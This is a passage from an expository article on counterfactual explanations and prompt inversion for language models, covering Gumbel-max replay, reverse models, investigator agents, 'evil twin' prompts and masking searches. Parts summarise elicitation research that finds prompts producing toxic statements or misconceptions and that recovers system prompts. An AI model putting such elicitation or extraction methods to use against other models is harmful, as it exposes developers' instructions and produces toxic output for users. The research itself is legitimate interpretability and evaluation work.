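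The last step in a chain may also not depend on the first, even if each step depends on the one before it. Mueller's example is a hiker who sees a boulder rolling toward him, ducks and survives. He ducked because of the boulder and survived because he ducked, but he didn't survive because of the boulder. Similarly, if a prompt contains a wrong subtotal, a model may correct it and give the right total. The correction depends on the wrong subtotal, and the right total depends on the correction. But the right total doesn't depend on the wrong subtotal, since the model would also have given it if the subtotal had been correct. We therefore have to test a prompt's effect on the final answer directly, even if we know how each step affects the next.

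### Edits that change several things

Suppose a model often refuses the request "Tell me how to kill this stupid process", where "process" means a running program. A developer suspects that the rude wording causes the refusals and tries "Could you please tell me how to stop this process?" Refusals fall from 24 in 30 to 3 in 30.

The edit is valid, but it changed the tone and also replaced "kill" with "stop". The developer can separate the two changes by testing the other two combinations of tone and word. If the polite request with "kill" gets 23 refusals and the rude one with "stop" gets 4, the word was the cause and the tone hardly mattered.

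The original edit poses no problem for Lewis's account, because the model would have refused less often if the user had sent the second text. The mistake was to describe the difference between the texts as politeness. In Woodward's terms, the edit wasn't an intervention on politeness, because it also affected the output through something other than politeness.

Requiring the closest valid edit can help. Replacing "kill" with "stop" is a much smaller change than rewriting the whole request, so a search for small edits would probably have found it first. Freiesleben makes the same argument about loans. A model rejects a woman's application but would accept either of two edited versions, which are identical except that the second also changes her gender to male. If she sees only the second, she will think that gender played a part, although it had no effect.

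A single word can carry several features. Replacing "nurse" with "surgeon" changes the profession, the likely salary and the gender that many readers would assume. No smaller edit separates these, so a researcher needs several edits that all change the feature being tested but differ in what else they change. Adding a fact to a prompt also makes the prompt longer, so the natural control is to add an irrelevant fact of the same length. Experiments that test explanations on many new edits need a way to filter out edits that change too much.

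### Edits that work for no statable reason

The smallest edit that changes a model's output may make no sense as a reason for that output. In another of Freiesleben's examples, a loan applicant gets approved by claiming to have two more pets than she does. The false application is an adversarial example, an input designed to make a model give a wrong answer.

As Wachter and colleagues noted, a search for counterfactuals can also produce adversarial examples. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactuals and adversarial examples are equivalent. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) goes further and calls counterfactuals and adversarial examples themselves formally equivalent. In Browne and Swift's view, a counterfactual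 counts as an explanation when people can interpret the features that changed. For example, people can interpret a change like "two more pets" but not slight changes to the values of hundreds of pixels.

Freiesleben argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ because only adversarial examples must be misclassified. A perfect classifier would therefore still have counterfactuals, since some nearby input belongs to a different class, but no adversarial examples. An adversarial example also needn't be as close as possible to the original input, since an attack that changes slightly more than necessary still works.

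This distinction applies only to tasks that have a correct answer, such as classifying a film review. If changing a comma in the prompt alters the ending of a story that a language model writes, there is no correct ending to compare the new one with.

Freiesleben also explains why searches in image data mostly find adversarial examples. Images of different classes are far apart, so an input that is close to the original but gets a different label is probably unlike anything in the training data, and the model is unreliable on such inputs. A search for the smallest prompt edit that changes the output could have the same problem.

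Researchers disagree about why adversarial examples exist. Freiesleben reports one view, that models use patterns that predict the right answer but that people don't use. If so, an edit that looks meaningless may change a pattern the model learned from its data, even though nobody could state that pattern as a reason.

If changing a comma changes the output, the comma is a cause by Lewis's definition, since the output depended on it. But this explains little in Woodward's sense unless the comma has a similar effect in other prompts. Otherwise, we have learned about one point near the decision boundary and can't predict what any other change would do.

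### What this response would have been

A user may want to know whether a particular response would have been different if the prompt had been changed. Rerunning the model with the changed prompt doesn't quite answer this, because the rerun samples new random tokens, so the response might have changed even with the original prompt.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) describes the difference using computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Rerunning the model on a changed prompt is an intervention and yields a new, unrelated response. A counterfactual in Pearl's stricter sense is the response the model would have given to the changed prompt on the same occasion, with the same random draws in sampling.

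*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz et al., 2024) gives the example of a model's output that its favorite color is blue, the color of the sea. If we change "blue" to "purple" and generate the rest with new random draws, the output might continue with thanks to the user for asking. If we reuse the original random draws, it would continue by describing purple as the color of lavender.

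To hold the luck fixed, we have to separate it from the model's probabilities. Both groups use the Gumbel-max trick, which generates each token as follows:

1. The model computes the probability pₜ of every token t in the vocabulary.
2. The sampler draws a random number Uₜ for every token, independently, from the Gumbel distribution, for which P(U ≤ u) = exp(−exp(−u)).
3. The sampler picks the token with the highest score, log pₜ + Uₜ.

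This procedure picks each token with exactly the probability pₜ, so its responses have the same distribution as those of ordinary sampling, but all the randomness is in the numbers Uₜ. To find out what the response would have been with a different prompt, we let the model compute new probabilities from that prompt and pick again with the same Uₜ, one token after another.

Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each step so that they can reproduce the numbers later. If nobody saved them, Ravfogel and colleagues can infer numbers that fit the observed text:

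1. Draw a score for the token that the model actually produced, from the distribution of the highest score.
2. Draw a score for every other token from its own distribution, allowing only values below the winning score.
3. Subtract log pₜ from each score to get Uₜ.

Many sets of numbers fit the same text, so repeating the process gives a range of possible responses. Ravfogel and colleagues mainly study changes to the model itself. In one case, they edited GPT-2 XL to place the Louvre in Rome rather than Paris. In the replayed text, the museum's founder and founding date also changed, so the edit had side effects.

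The method is easiest to follow with two tokens. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.60 under the real prompt and 0.45 under a changed one. Under the real prompt, "yes" wins if

log 0.60 + U_yes > log 0.40 + U_no

which means that U_yes − U_no must be greater than log(0.40/0.60), or about −0.41. Under the changed prompt, it must be greater than log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. There are three possibilities:

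| U_yes − U_no | Share of runs | Real prompt | Changed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.20 | 45% | yes | yes |
| between −0.41 and 0.20 | 15% | yes | no |
| below −0.41 | 40% | no | no |

If we observed "yes", we are in one of the first two rows, and the probability that the answer would still have been "yes" under the changed prompt is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. A fresh run of the changed prompt gives "yes" with probability only 0.45. If we observed "no", the answer would certainly have stayed "no". Over many runs the two methods agree, since 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.45.

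The observed answer has an advantage because of a property called counterfactual stability. The replay can switch to another token only if that token's probability rose relative to the observed token's. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the method always raises the probability of the observed token.

Chatzi and colleagues tested the method on two open models with 2,000 questions, changing one token in the first half of each answer and, separately, one in the second half. The replayed text was closer to the original than freshly sampled text was, as intended, but it can still diverge. In a story about a treasure-hunting captain, they changed her name from Lyra to Maeve. The new version matched the original word for word at first, but it ended with Maeve reunited with a lost love, whereas Lyra had ended up alone with her regrets. The random numbers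 were the same, so the new name must have shifted the probabilities enough to change one word, which then affected the later text. It would be a stretch to say that the name explains the happy ending.

Replaying can also reveal an effect that a comparison of groups misses. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 invent census records for 114 people, and the median income was the same for men and women. When they switched each person's sex and replayed the rest of the record, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose.

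### Is the luck part of the model?

The figure of 0.75 depends on an assumption about how the sampler works. From the two probabilities alone, we can conclude only that an observed "yes" would have stayed "yes" with a probability between about 0.08 and 0.75. Gumbel-max gives the highest value in this range. A sampler that gave the lowest value would turn a "yes" under one prompt into a "no" under the other as often as the two probabilities allow. It would still produce the right share of each answer, so no number of ordinary runs could rule it out.

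With more than two tokens, even standard samplers can give different counterfactual outputs. One common method lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, gives each a length equal to its probability, and picks the token at a random point. Suppose "yes", "no" and "maybe" have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the changed prompt makes them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. If the random point is kept the same, an observed "maybe" always stays "maybe" when the tokens are in that order, but always becomes "no" when the order is "yes", "maybe", "no".

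Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of mechanism needs justification, and they appeal to a model of human choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. In that model, each option gets a score plus independent noise, and the option with the highest total is chosen. If a language model's sampler works like this with more than two tokens, the noise must follow the Gumbel distribution. This makes the method less arbitrary, but it doesn't show that real samplers work this way.

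Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects that the Gumbel-max method misdescribes the model. On a literal description, a language model runs on a deterministic computer that generates pseudo-random numbers, perhaps from the time of day. Its answer to a different prompt could then depend on whether we imagine asking on Tuesday or Wednesday, which is surely irrelevant. On the description its designers intended, the model samples at random, and there are no hidden numbers to hold fixed. The Gumbel-max method fits neither description, because it replaces the sampler and assumes that the model is still the same.

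Beckers proposes treating the randomness as real. What happened under the actual prompt then tells us nothing about what would have happened under a different one, so the counterfactual probability is simply the probability on a fresh run:

P(y* would have been the output | x gave y, prompt x* instead) = P(y* | x*)

In our example this gives 0.45, whether we observed "yes" or "no". Anyone who can run the model can estimate this value, including users of commercial models who can't change the sampler. Beckers adds that stability is the wrong bias for counterfactual explanations, which look for small edits that produce a very different output. A method that favors the observed answer makes such edits harder to find.

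But under Beckers's simple rule, an output might have been different even if the edit has no effect on the model's probabilities. Suppose we add a space to the prompt and the probability of "yes" stays at exactly 0.60. The simple rule gives a 40% chance that an observed "yes" would have been "no", whereas under Gumbel-max the answer would certainly have been the same. Beckers gives a more extreme example, in which a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000 and every number is equally likely under both prompts. The probability that the same number would have come up is 1/1,000 under the simple rule and 1 under a rule with stability. Beckers accepts the 1/1,000 figure. To measure an edit's effect with the simple rule, we therefore have to compare outputs from the edited prompt with reruns of the original. In our earlier example, the edit raises the chance of a "no" from 40% to 55%.

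Beckers also shows how to add stability without Gumbel noise, by excluding every other output whose probability didn't rise proportionally more than the observed output's. With our numbers, this excludes nothing after an observed "yes", so the probability of "yes" under the changed prompt is still 0.45. After an observed "no", it excludes "yes", so that probability is 0. The average over many runs would be 0.60 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.27, although the model outputs "yes" to the changed prompt 45% of the time. Beckers presents such rules as deliberate biases for particular purposes, and this one would estimate an edit's effect poorly.

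The case for holding chance events fixed is stronger when they happen in the outside world. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, study an agent that configures a mobile network at an operator's request. If the operator asks how the network would have performed under a different request, it makes sense to keep the phones' positions from that occasion. In 100 test cases, the researchers inferred the network conditions and replayed the episode in a simulator. Their mean error for data speed was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for rerunning the whole system. But the test favored replaying, because the researchers defined the true answer as the result with the same random seed.

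### Which claims each kind can support

| Counterfactual | Effect claim | Driver claim | Process claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One edit, fresh runs | yes | only for the whole difference between the texts | no |
| Edits that separate and combine the possible causes | yes | yes, for a named feature | no |
| Edit with no statable reason | yes | for that text, but no general feature | no |
| Replay with the same random numbers | yes, on average | for one response, if we accept the sampler | no |

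A modest driver claim about one sampled response doesn't depend on the choice between Gumbel-max and Beckers's rule. With any fixed mechanism that matches the two probabilities, at least a quarter of the "yes" answers (15 of every 60) would have been "no" under the changed prompt. Under Beckers's rule, the share is 55%. We can't tell for certain from either figure whether a particular "yes" would have switched.

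Replaying a response uses only the probabilities that the network outputs, so it can't support a claim about the model's internal process any more than a fresh run can.

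## Reconstructing an input from the output

Someone who has a response but not the prompt can't edit the prompt to see how the response changes. They can only look for an input that would have produced the response, a task called prompt inversion. Suhail and colleagues define a solution as any prompt that leads to close enough responses, even if nobody typed it.

An enormous number of prompts can usually produce the same text output. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different prompts of 20 tokens. If a model gives each of them a one-token answer, the average answer belongs to more than 10⁸⁵ prompts. Most of these prompts are nonsense, but many are not. "Roger Federer" is the answer to dozens of questions about tennis. A longer response narrows the set, but rarely to a single prompt, since a prompt can also include the response and ask the model to repeat it.

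Researchers score reconstructed prompts in two ways. If they know the original prompt, they can measure how much of it the reconstruction recovers. They can also test the reconstruction's validity by running the model on it. A reconstruction can do well on one test and badly on the other.

### The strongest prompt and the likeliest one

Suppose a model's reply rhymes, and we want to know what the user asked. To keep the example small, suppose that there are only three possibilities: an ordinary request, a request for a birthday message, and an explicit instruction to reply in rhyme. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each context x after we have seen the output y:

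P(x | y) = P(y | x) P(x) / Σ P(y | x′) P(x′)

The prior P(x) is the share of users who send that kind of prompt, and the sum in the denominator runs over all three contexts.

| Context | Prior | Probability of a rhyming reply | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.23 |
| Birthday message | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.040 | 0.52 |
| Instruction to rhyme | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.019 | 0.25 |

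The instruction produces rhymes most reliably, but so few users give it that a rhyming reply is about twice as likely to have come from the birthday message. Ordinary requests hardly ever lead to rhymes, but they are so common that they account for almost a quarter of the rhyming replies. A search for the prompt that makes the output most probable would return the instruction and be wrong three times out of four. Choosing the birthday message, which is the most likely source, would still be wrong 48% of the time.

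We can be more confident about what several possible contexts share than about any one of them. The birthday message and the instruction both give the model a reason to rhyme, and their probabilities add up to 0.77.

More outputs from the same prompt also help identify the input. If a second reply rhymes too, the probability of an ordinary request falls below 1%, while the birthday message stays at 52% and the instruction rises to 47%. After a third rhyme, the instruction is the most likely context, at 63%.

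The reconstructed input depends heavily on the prior, which should describe the prompts that the model's users actually send. Most inversion methods learn their prior from whatever prompts or texts they train on, and some have no prior.

### Running a language model in reverse

A reverse language model predicts each token from the tokens that come after it. Given a response y, it writes a prompt of n tokens from the last token to the first:

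P(x | y) = P(xₙ | y) × P(xₙ₋₁ | xₙ, y) × … × P(x₁ | x₂, …, xₙ, y)

Pfau, Infanger and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors using Reverse Language Models*, trained a reverse language model with 160 million parameters on text in reversed token order. They used it to guide a search for openings that Pythia-160m, a small open model, would continue with a given toxic statement. These openings made the statements more probable than openings from the best gradient-based search of the time did, and were more likely to have the same effect on Llama 2, a larger model from Meta. Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LEDOM*, trained reverse models on a larger scale and used them, among other things, to rank an ordinary model's answers by how well the question could be reconstructed from each answer.

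A reverse model trained on ordinary text learns what people usually write before a given passage, which may differ from what would make a particular language model produce it. To avoid this problem, Suhail and colleagues train an inverse model on the target model's own output. For every token in the vocabulary, the target model generates a text of up to 256 tokens that begins with that token. The inverse model starts untrained and learns to predict these texts backwards. It then trains on 400 real prompts and the target's responses to learn what prompts look like.

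They tested the method on 100 further prompts to Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, and measured token F1, which combines the share of reconstructed tokens that are correct with the share of original tokens recovered. The reconstructed prompts scored 64%, compared with 21% for the best version of an earlier method. When they ran Qwen on the reconstructions, its responses scored 61% against the original responses, compared with 19% for the earlier method. The inverse model was much worse at reconstructing prompts from Llama 2's responses, with a token F1 of 12%.

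The ranking changes when prompts are compared by meaning rather than exact words. Measured by the cosine between text embeddings, the earlier method's prompts were slightly closer to the originals, at 89% against 86%. Another method asks a language model to guess a prompt and then refines the guesses. Its prompts were only 65% similar to the originals, but the responses to them were 89% similar to the original responses, about the same as with Suhail and colleagues' method. A prompt can therefore be quite different from the original and still get a response with nearly the same meaning. The margins of error are around 9 points, so the comparison doesn't show which method gets the closest responses.

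### What the probabilities add

Methods rarely recover a prompt word for word from the output text alone. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested earlier methods on user prompts from eight datasets, and the best recovered about 4% exactly. The paper also tested them on 500 system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's message. None of the methods recovered any of these exactly, although one method's reconstructions had a cosine similarity of 91% to the originals.

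The sampled text contains only a small part of what the model computed, since the prompt affects the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each step. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) trained an inverter to reconstruct the prompt from the probabilities at many consecutive steps of the response. They used about two million instructions as training prompts, each paired with the probabilities that the target model computed while responding.

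The main obstacle was the amount of data, because each generation step produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which can have more than 100,000 tokens. But the model computes all these probabilities from a single vector of a few thousand numbers in its last layer. Nazir and colleagues show that a small selection of the probabilities is enough to recover this vector up to a fixed linear transformation, so the inverter can use many generation steps without losing information.

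The table gives the share of prompts that inverters recovered exactly.

| Test prompts | Llama 2 Chat, best earlier method | Llama 2 Chat, Nazir and colleagues | Llama 3 Instruct, Nazir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 23% | 51% | 33% |
| Requests for code | 17% | 60% | 22% |
| Conversations with an assistant | 7% | 13% | 5% |

The Llama 3 results use the first 32 steps of each response and the Llama 2 results use the first 64, which may explain part of the difference. Nazir and colleagues suspect that Llama 3's more extensive training in following instructions safely also makes it harder to invert.

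Longer responses made prompts easier to recover because some details of a prompt affect the probabilities only late in the response. An inverter trained on 16 steps recovered 23% of the code prompts when given 16 steps and 57% when given 32.

### Investigator models

A developer may care less about the original prompt than about whether any ordinary prompt would produce a certain output. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) train investigator models that take a target string or a description of a behavior and write a prompt meant to produce it.

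For target strings, its training has three stages:

1. The target model continues a large number of texts, and the investigator learns to predict each text from its continuation, much as a reverse model does.
2. The investigator writes several prompts for each target string. The researchers compute how probable each prompt makes the string and train the investigator to prefer the more effective prompts.
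3. They repeat the second stage with a penalty for prompts like those from earlier rounds, so that the investigator has to find new strategies.

The penalty is necessary because investigators otherwise tend to settle on a trivial solution. For the string "most inexhaustible source of magic", one wrote a prompt that began "repeat after me" and then gave the string itself. This prompt is valid, but it shows only that the model can repeat text. A later round found "Words are our", the start of a quotation attributed to J. K. Rowling, which the string completes. That prompt suggests where the model might have learned the phrase.

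Li and colleagues tested the method on 4,096 strings that Llama 3.1 8B generated from known passages of web text. The second stage raised the average log-probability of the target string from −1.23 to −0.92, but more than halved the diversity of the prompts, measured by entropy. Combining the investigators from all rounds produced more diverse prompts than the first stage, and the best prompt from several attempts was better than the best from the second stage alone.

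The training objective shows how investigators relate to Bayes' rule. For a target string y, the investigator's distribution over prompts, q, should maximize

E[log P(y | x)] + β₁ H(q) + β₂ E[log P(x)]

where the averages are over prompts from q. The first term rewards effective prompts, the second rewards diversity (H is the entropy) and the third rewards fluent text. If both weights are 1, the best q is exactly the Bayesian posterior, with the language model's own probabilities as the prior. For other weights, the solution is

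q(x) ∝ P(y | x)^(1/β₁) × P(x)^(β₂/β₁)

In the test with known passages, β₁ was 0.6 and β₂ was 0.1. With these weights, an investigator that solved our rhyming example perfectly would propose the instruction to rhyme 70% of the time, the birthday message 30% and the ordinary request 0.2%, although the ordinary request has a 23% chance of being the real context. The weights are sensible for finding prompts that produce the output, but they misrepresent what users probably typed.

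Li and colleagues also trained investigators to produce behaviors. In one experiment, the targets were 3,600 common misconceptions, such as the belief that red capes anger bulls. A language model judged whether the response supported the misconception. With 25 attempts for each target, the investigators succeeded for 85% of the misconceptions, compared with 82% for an investigator with only the first stage of training. The investigators also succeeded for 81% of 3,804 descriptions of disordered behavior from a psychiatric manual.

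Finding a prompt that elicits a behavior can change how we interpret the behavior. An investigator who wanted a model to support the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires wrote a first-person account of being bitten. The model replied that an enzyme in the vampire's saliva alters the victim's DNA. The reply counted as a false statement of fact, but the model seems to have been continuing a story, so we can't infer that it would say the same in answer to a sincere question.

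### Prompts that look like nonsense

Without a prior, a search for effective prompts often ends in gibberish. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, started with 100 ordinary prompts and sampled 100 responses to each from Vicuna, an open chat model. For each prompt, they then searched for another one under which the same responses were as probable as possible. They called the results evil twins, since people can't understand them but they work much like the originals. To measure the difference between an original prompt x and its twin x′, they estimated the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

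KL = average over responses y to x of [log P(y | x) − log P(y | x′)]

It is zero if the two prompts give every response the same probability.

One of the original prompts asks for an opinion on problems that could arise from using AI. GPT-4, which had seen the 100 responses, suggested a sensible paraphrase: "What are some issues that might be caused by the use of AI?" Its divergence from the original was 14.0, while that of the evil twin, a jumble of word fragments from several languages, was only 4.3. For 92% of the 100 prompts, the twin that started from GPT-4's suggestion came closer to the original than the suggestion did.

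"Twin" is a slight exaggeration. With natural logarithms, a divergence of 4.3 means that a typical response to the original is about 70 times less probable under the twin. It is more than a million times less probable under the paraphrase. These are probabilities of whole responses, so small differences at each token multiply, and even a good paraphrase can have a high divergence.

Many of the twins contain readable words from the original, such as "aerate soil", but their strange tokens matter too. When Melamed and colleagues replaced one token at a time with a placeholder, the output generally changed more for the twins than for the natural prompts. The twins also worked on other models. GPT-4 gave the top rating to 75 of 100 responses from Google's Gemini Pro, but only to 36 of 100 from Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku.

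These results show that a prompt can be valid without being plausible. Requiring plausibility can make a prompt less effective. When Melamed and colleagues penalized unnatural text, the twins became more readable, but in 70% of comparisons they were further from the original than twins made without the penalty.

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, argue that gibberish results from leaving out the prior. Instead of maximizing P(y | x) alone, they sample from the posterior. A reverse model writes a first question for a given answer. The algorithm then repeatedly proposes to replace, insert or delete words, and it accepts the new question x′ with probability

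min(1, [P(y | x′) P(x′) Q(x | x′)] / [P(y | x) P(x) Q(x′ | x)])

where Q is the probability of proposing that change. A change that makes the question more natural can therefore be accepted even if it makes the answer slightly less probable. In the long run, this procedure visits each question in proportion to its posterior probability.

They tested it on 371 trivia questions and answers with a small Llama model. A language model judged which of four methods had found the most natural question for each answer, and the Bayesian method won 329 times. But natural questions weren't necessarily the right ones. For the answer "Roger Federer", the original question was about the most Wimbledon singles titles, and the method returned "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page". The paper prints four Bayesian reconstructions alongside those from the other methods, and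 two of the four don't produce the original answer. For example, a reconstructed question about the First World War led the model to answer "France" instead of naming the two alliances.

Evil twins also let us test whether prompts with similar outputs are processed similarly. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) report in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* that optimized prompts consist mostly of punctuation and nouns that are relatively rare in training data, and that a small subset of the model's activations is enough to distinguish them from natural prompts. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) cite an earlier analysis in *Evil twins are not that evil*, which found that machine-made prompts often took different paths through the network's layers than comparable natural text.

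This evidence counts against inferring that a model processes two prompts the same way because it gives the same output for both, but it isn't conclusive. The activations that distinguish the two kinds of prompt might only reflect that the text is odd, while the network produces the answer in the same way for both.

### Activations identify the input

Many prompts can lead to the same text, but Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language models are injective and hence invertible* that in a standard language model, different prompts give different activations at the last token, with probability 1. A function that never gives the same output for different inputs is called injective.

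The proof treats the distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the network's parameters. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a line drawn on a plane. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing parameters for which the distance isn't zero. Training starts from random parameters, which have no chance of landing in that set. The researchers also show that a finite number of ordinary training steps can't move them there.

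Collisions are still possible if someone builds them in, for instance by giving two tokens identical embeddings. Real computers also round numbers, which the theorem doesn't cover. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore compared the activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in several models and found no collisions. They then took the 10 prompts with the closest activations, added every possible next token to each, and again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

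They also recovered prompts exactly, using an algorithm that needs the activations at every position in one layer. It works from left to right, trying tokens at each position until the activation matches. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, including some random strings, it recovered every token from GPT-2's activations. The last activation alone would be enough in principle, but the researchers leave finding an efficient way to use it to future work.

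If the last layer's vector identifies the prompt, as the theorem states, and the next-token probabilities preserve that vector, as Nazir and colleagues argue, then a complete and exact set of those probabilities also identifies the prompt. Their inverter would then have failed on Llama 3 even though the probabilities contained the information it needed. The prompt becomes ambiguous when the model samples one token and the probabilities are lost.

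Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if an attempt to read a prompt from activations fails, the information is still there. They consider this a sound basis for interpretability research. But information can be present in an activation without affecting the output. For example, adding a space to the end of a prompt changes the activation, as the theorem requires, even if the model's answer stays the same.

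Exact recovery also returns only the prompt, which most people seeking an explanation already have. For example, the researchers who traced Claude's Russian reply to faulty training data knew the full prompt from the start.

Approximate recovery can be more useful than exact recovery for explaining an activation. If a dozen different texts produce nearly the same activation, it probably represents something they have in common. De Schamphelaere and colleagues describe an earlier method, InversionView, that samples such texts from a model trained to reconstruct the original. They instead train a model with reinforcement learning, rewarding text whose activation points in nearly the same direction as the target activation. Its texts reached a cosine similarity of 0.80 with one attempt and 0.87 with the best of 64 attempts, compared with 0.60 for the best match in a collection of 10 million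 tokens.

A generated text can name a theme that the original passage only implies, which an exact copy would not do. In one example, the passage mentions a telegram, a ration book and a missing photograph, but never war. The generated text is about a woman whose husband or son did not return from the war. Across 102 passages with an unstated theme, at least one of eight generated texts named the theme for 28% of them. A method that describes activations in words named it for 48%, but a description can't be checked by simply running the model on it.

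Rewarding only the best match creates a problem similar to the "repeat after me" problem. De Schamphelaere and colleagues also had a language model describe what activates a given direction, based on the texts they had generated. These descriptions covered only 38% of the other texts that activated the direction, compared with 71% for descriptions based on real text. The generated texts were too similar to one another to show the full range of what activates the direction.

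### What a reconstructed input can support

A reconstructed input can support the claim about its effect even if it is probably not the real input. The instruction to rhyme would pass a fresh test 95% of the time, although it was the real context in only a quarter of cases.

For the driver claim, Bayesian reasoning can help show that the real context contained the feature in question. In the rhyming example, we could say with 77% confidence that the user gave the model some reason to rhyme. To show that the feature mattered, we need to compare prompts that differ in it. For example, we could replace "birthday message" with "office memo" in the reconstructed prompt and see whether the rate of rhyming falls from 50%. But if the user really sent an ordinary request, the driver claim is false, even if that edit clearly lowers the rate.

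A reconstructed input can't support a claim about how the model produced its output. The model may process two prompts differently even when they produce similar responses, as evil twins suggest. Matching an activation gives better evidence, but only about one layer and one position. It doesn't show how the network arrived at that activation or whether later layers use it.

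## Edits found by searching over prompts

Someone who has the original prompt can change it and see what happens to the output. Search procedures automate this, and most of them follow the same loop:

1. Choose a property of the output that a program can score, and a threshold for what counts as a change.
2. Propose edits to the prompt.
3. Run the model on each edited prompt.
4. Score the responses.
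5. Keep the edits that cross the threshold, and look for smaller ones that also cross it.

The loop returns only edits that pass a validity test, but an edit may pass by luck if the model samples its responses.

Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, write the task as an optimization problem:

minimize d(x, x′) subject to g(x, y, y′) ≥ δ

Here y and y′ are the model's responses to the original prompt x and the edited prompt x′, d counts the replaced pieces of text, and g is a score that the user chooses. For example, g can measure how strongly y′ contradicts y. In one example, Llama 3.1 gave an informative answer when asked about the most important part of its job, but not when asked about the worst part.

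*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2021) used the loop to explain text classifiers before ChatGPT existed. MiCE masks the words to which the classifier's output is most sensitive and has a second model fill the gaps with text that fits a different label. A binary search looks for the smallest share of masked words that still changes the classification. MiCE changed the label of nearly every film review in the test, editing 17% of the review's words on average. Polyjuice, also from 2021, generates varied edits with GPT-2, but a person has to specify the type of edit, such as negation or replacing a word.

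### Prompt-counterfactual explanations

Goethals and colleagues run every version of the prompt 10 times, or 100 times if the behavior is rare. They score the responses with a classifier and combine the scores into an average or a behavior rate. A prompt-counterfactual explanation is a set of words or sentences that, when masked, lowers this figure to a threshold, where masking any smaller part of the set would not.

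The algorithm works as follows when the units are words:

1. Run the original prompt, and stop if its score is not above the threshold, since there is no behavior to explain.
2. Replace each word in turn with underscores, run the new prompt and record its score.
3. Report every word that is enough on its own.
4. Combine the remaining words into sets and test them. Small sets come first, and among sets of the same size, those whose words had the lowest scores.
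5. When a set works, discard all larger sets that contain it. Stop after five explanations or 60 seconds.

Goethals and colleagues applied the algorithm to two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B. In their first case study, the models wrote news stories from headlines, and a classifier labeled each story as left, center or right. The researchers chose headlines that mostly led to right-leaning stories and looked for edits after which at most 5 in 10 stories leaned right. Masking a single word was usually enough. These words included names like "Trump" and "Netanyahu", but also words like "to" and "on".

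It's hard to believe that "to" gives a story its political leaning, so some of these results could be due to chance. Suppose that 70% of the stories from a ten-word headline lean right and that masking has no effect. Each masked version then has a 15% chance of scoring 5 or lower, so there is an 80% chance that at least one word will pass as an explanation.

There are too many scores of 0 or 1 in 10 for chance to explain, but the underscores that replace masked words might explain them. For the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", 8 of OLMo's 10 stories leaned right. Masking any one of "Trump", "Democrat", "accusation", "challenges" or "to" reduced this to 0 or 1. Since masking such different words had the same effect, the gap itself may matter more than which word is missing. Adding underscores to the headline without hiding any words would test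 this.

The words did help predict which new headlines would lead to right-leaning stories. Goethals and colleagues took the 20 words that appeared in explanations most often relative to their frequency in the prompts, and picked the 100 unused headlines that contained the most of these words. OLMo's stories leaned right 49.8% of the time for these headlines and 38.3% for 100 random ones. The difference could be due to topic, since headlines that mention Netanyahu differ from others in more than that one word. But when the researchers replaced the 20 words with synonyms, such as "legal case" for "lawsuit", the share fell to 31.4%. This is better evidence that the wording mattered, although they didn't check whether replacing other words with synonyms would have had the same effect.

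They included such a control in a study of story prompts, where they masked whole sentences to make the stories less negative. Paraphrasing the sentences named in the explanations lowered OLMo's average negativity from 0.39 to 0.28. Paraphrasing the same number of random sentences lowered it to 0.31, so most of the improvement came from paraphrasing in general. The comparison slightly understates the benefit of using the explanations to choose sentences, because in 31.6% of cases the random sentence was also in an explanation.

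The remaining case study looked at toxic text, which OLMo produced in only 0.6% of runs on a sample of prompts from a dataset designed to provoke it. The researchers selected the worst prompts and searched for words that, when masked, reduced toxic responses to 5 in 100 or fewer. They also had GPT-4o-mini write new prompts around five random words from the explanations, and 3.0% of OLMo's responses to these were toxic. When the five random words came from the worst prompts instead, 2.3% were toxic. Both rates are well above 0.6%, but with 100 prompts in each group, the difference between 3.0% and 2.3% could easily be chance.

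### Using edits to grade other explanations

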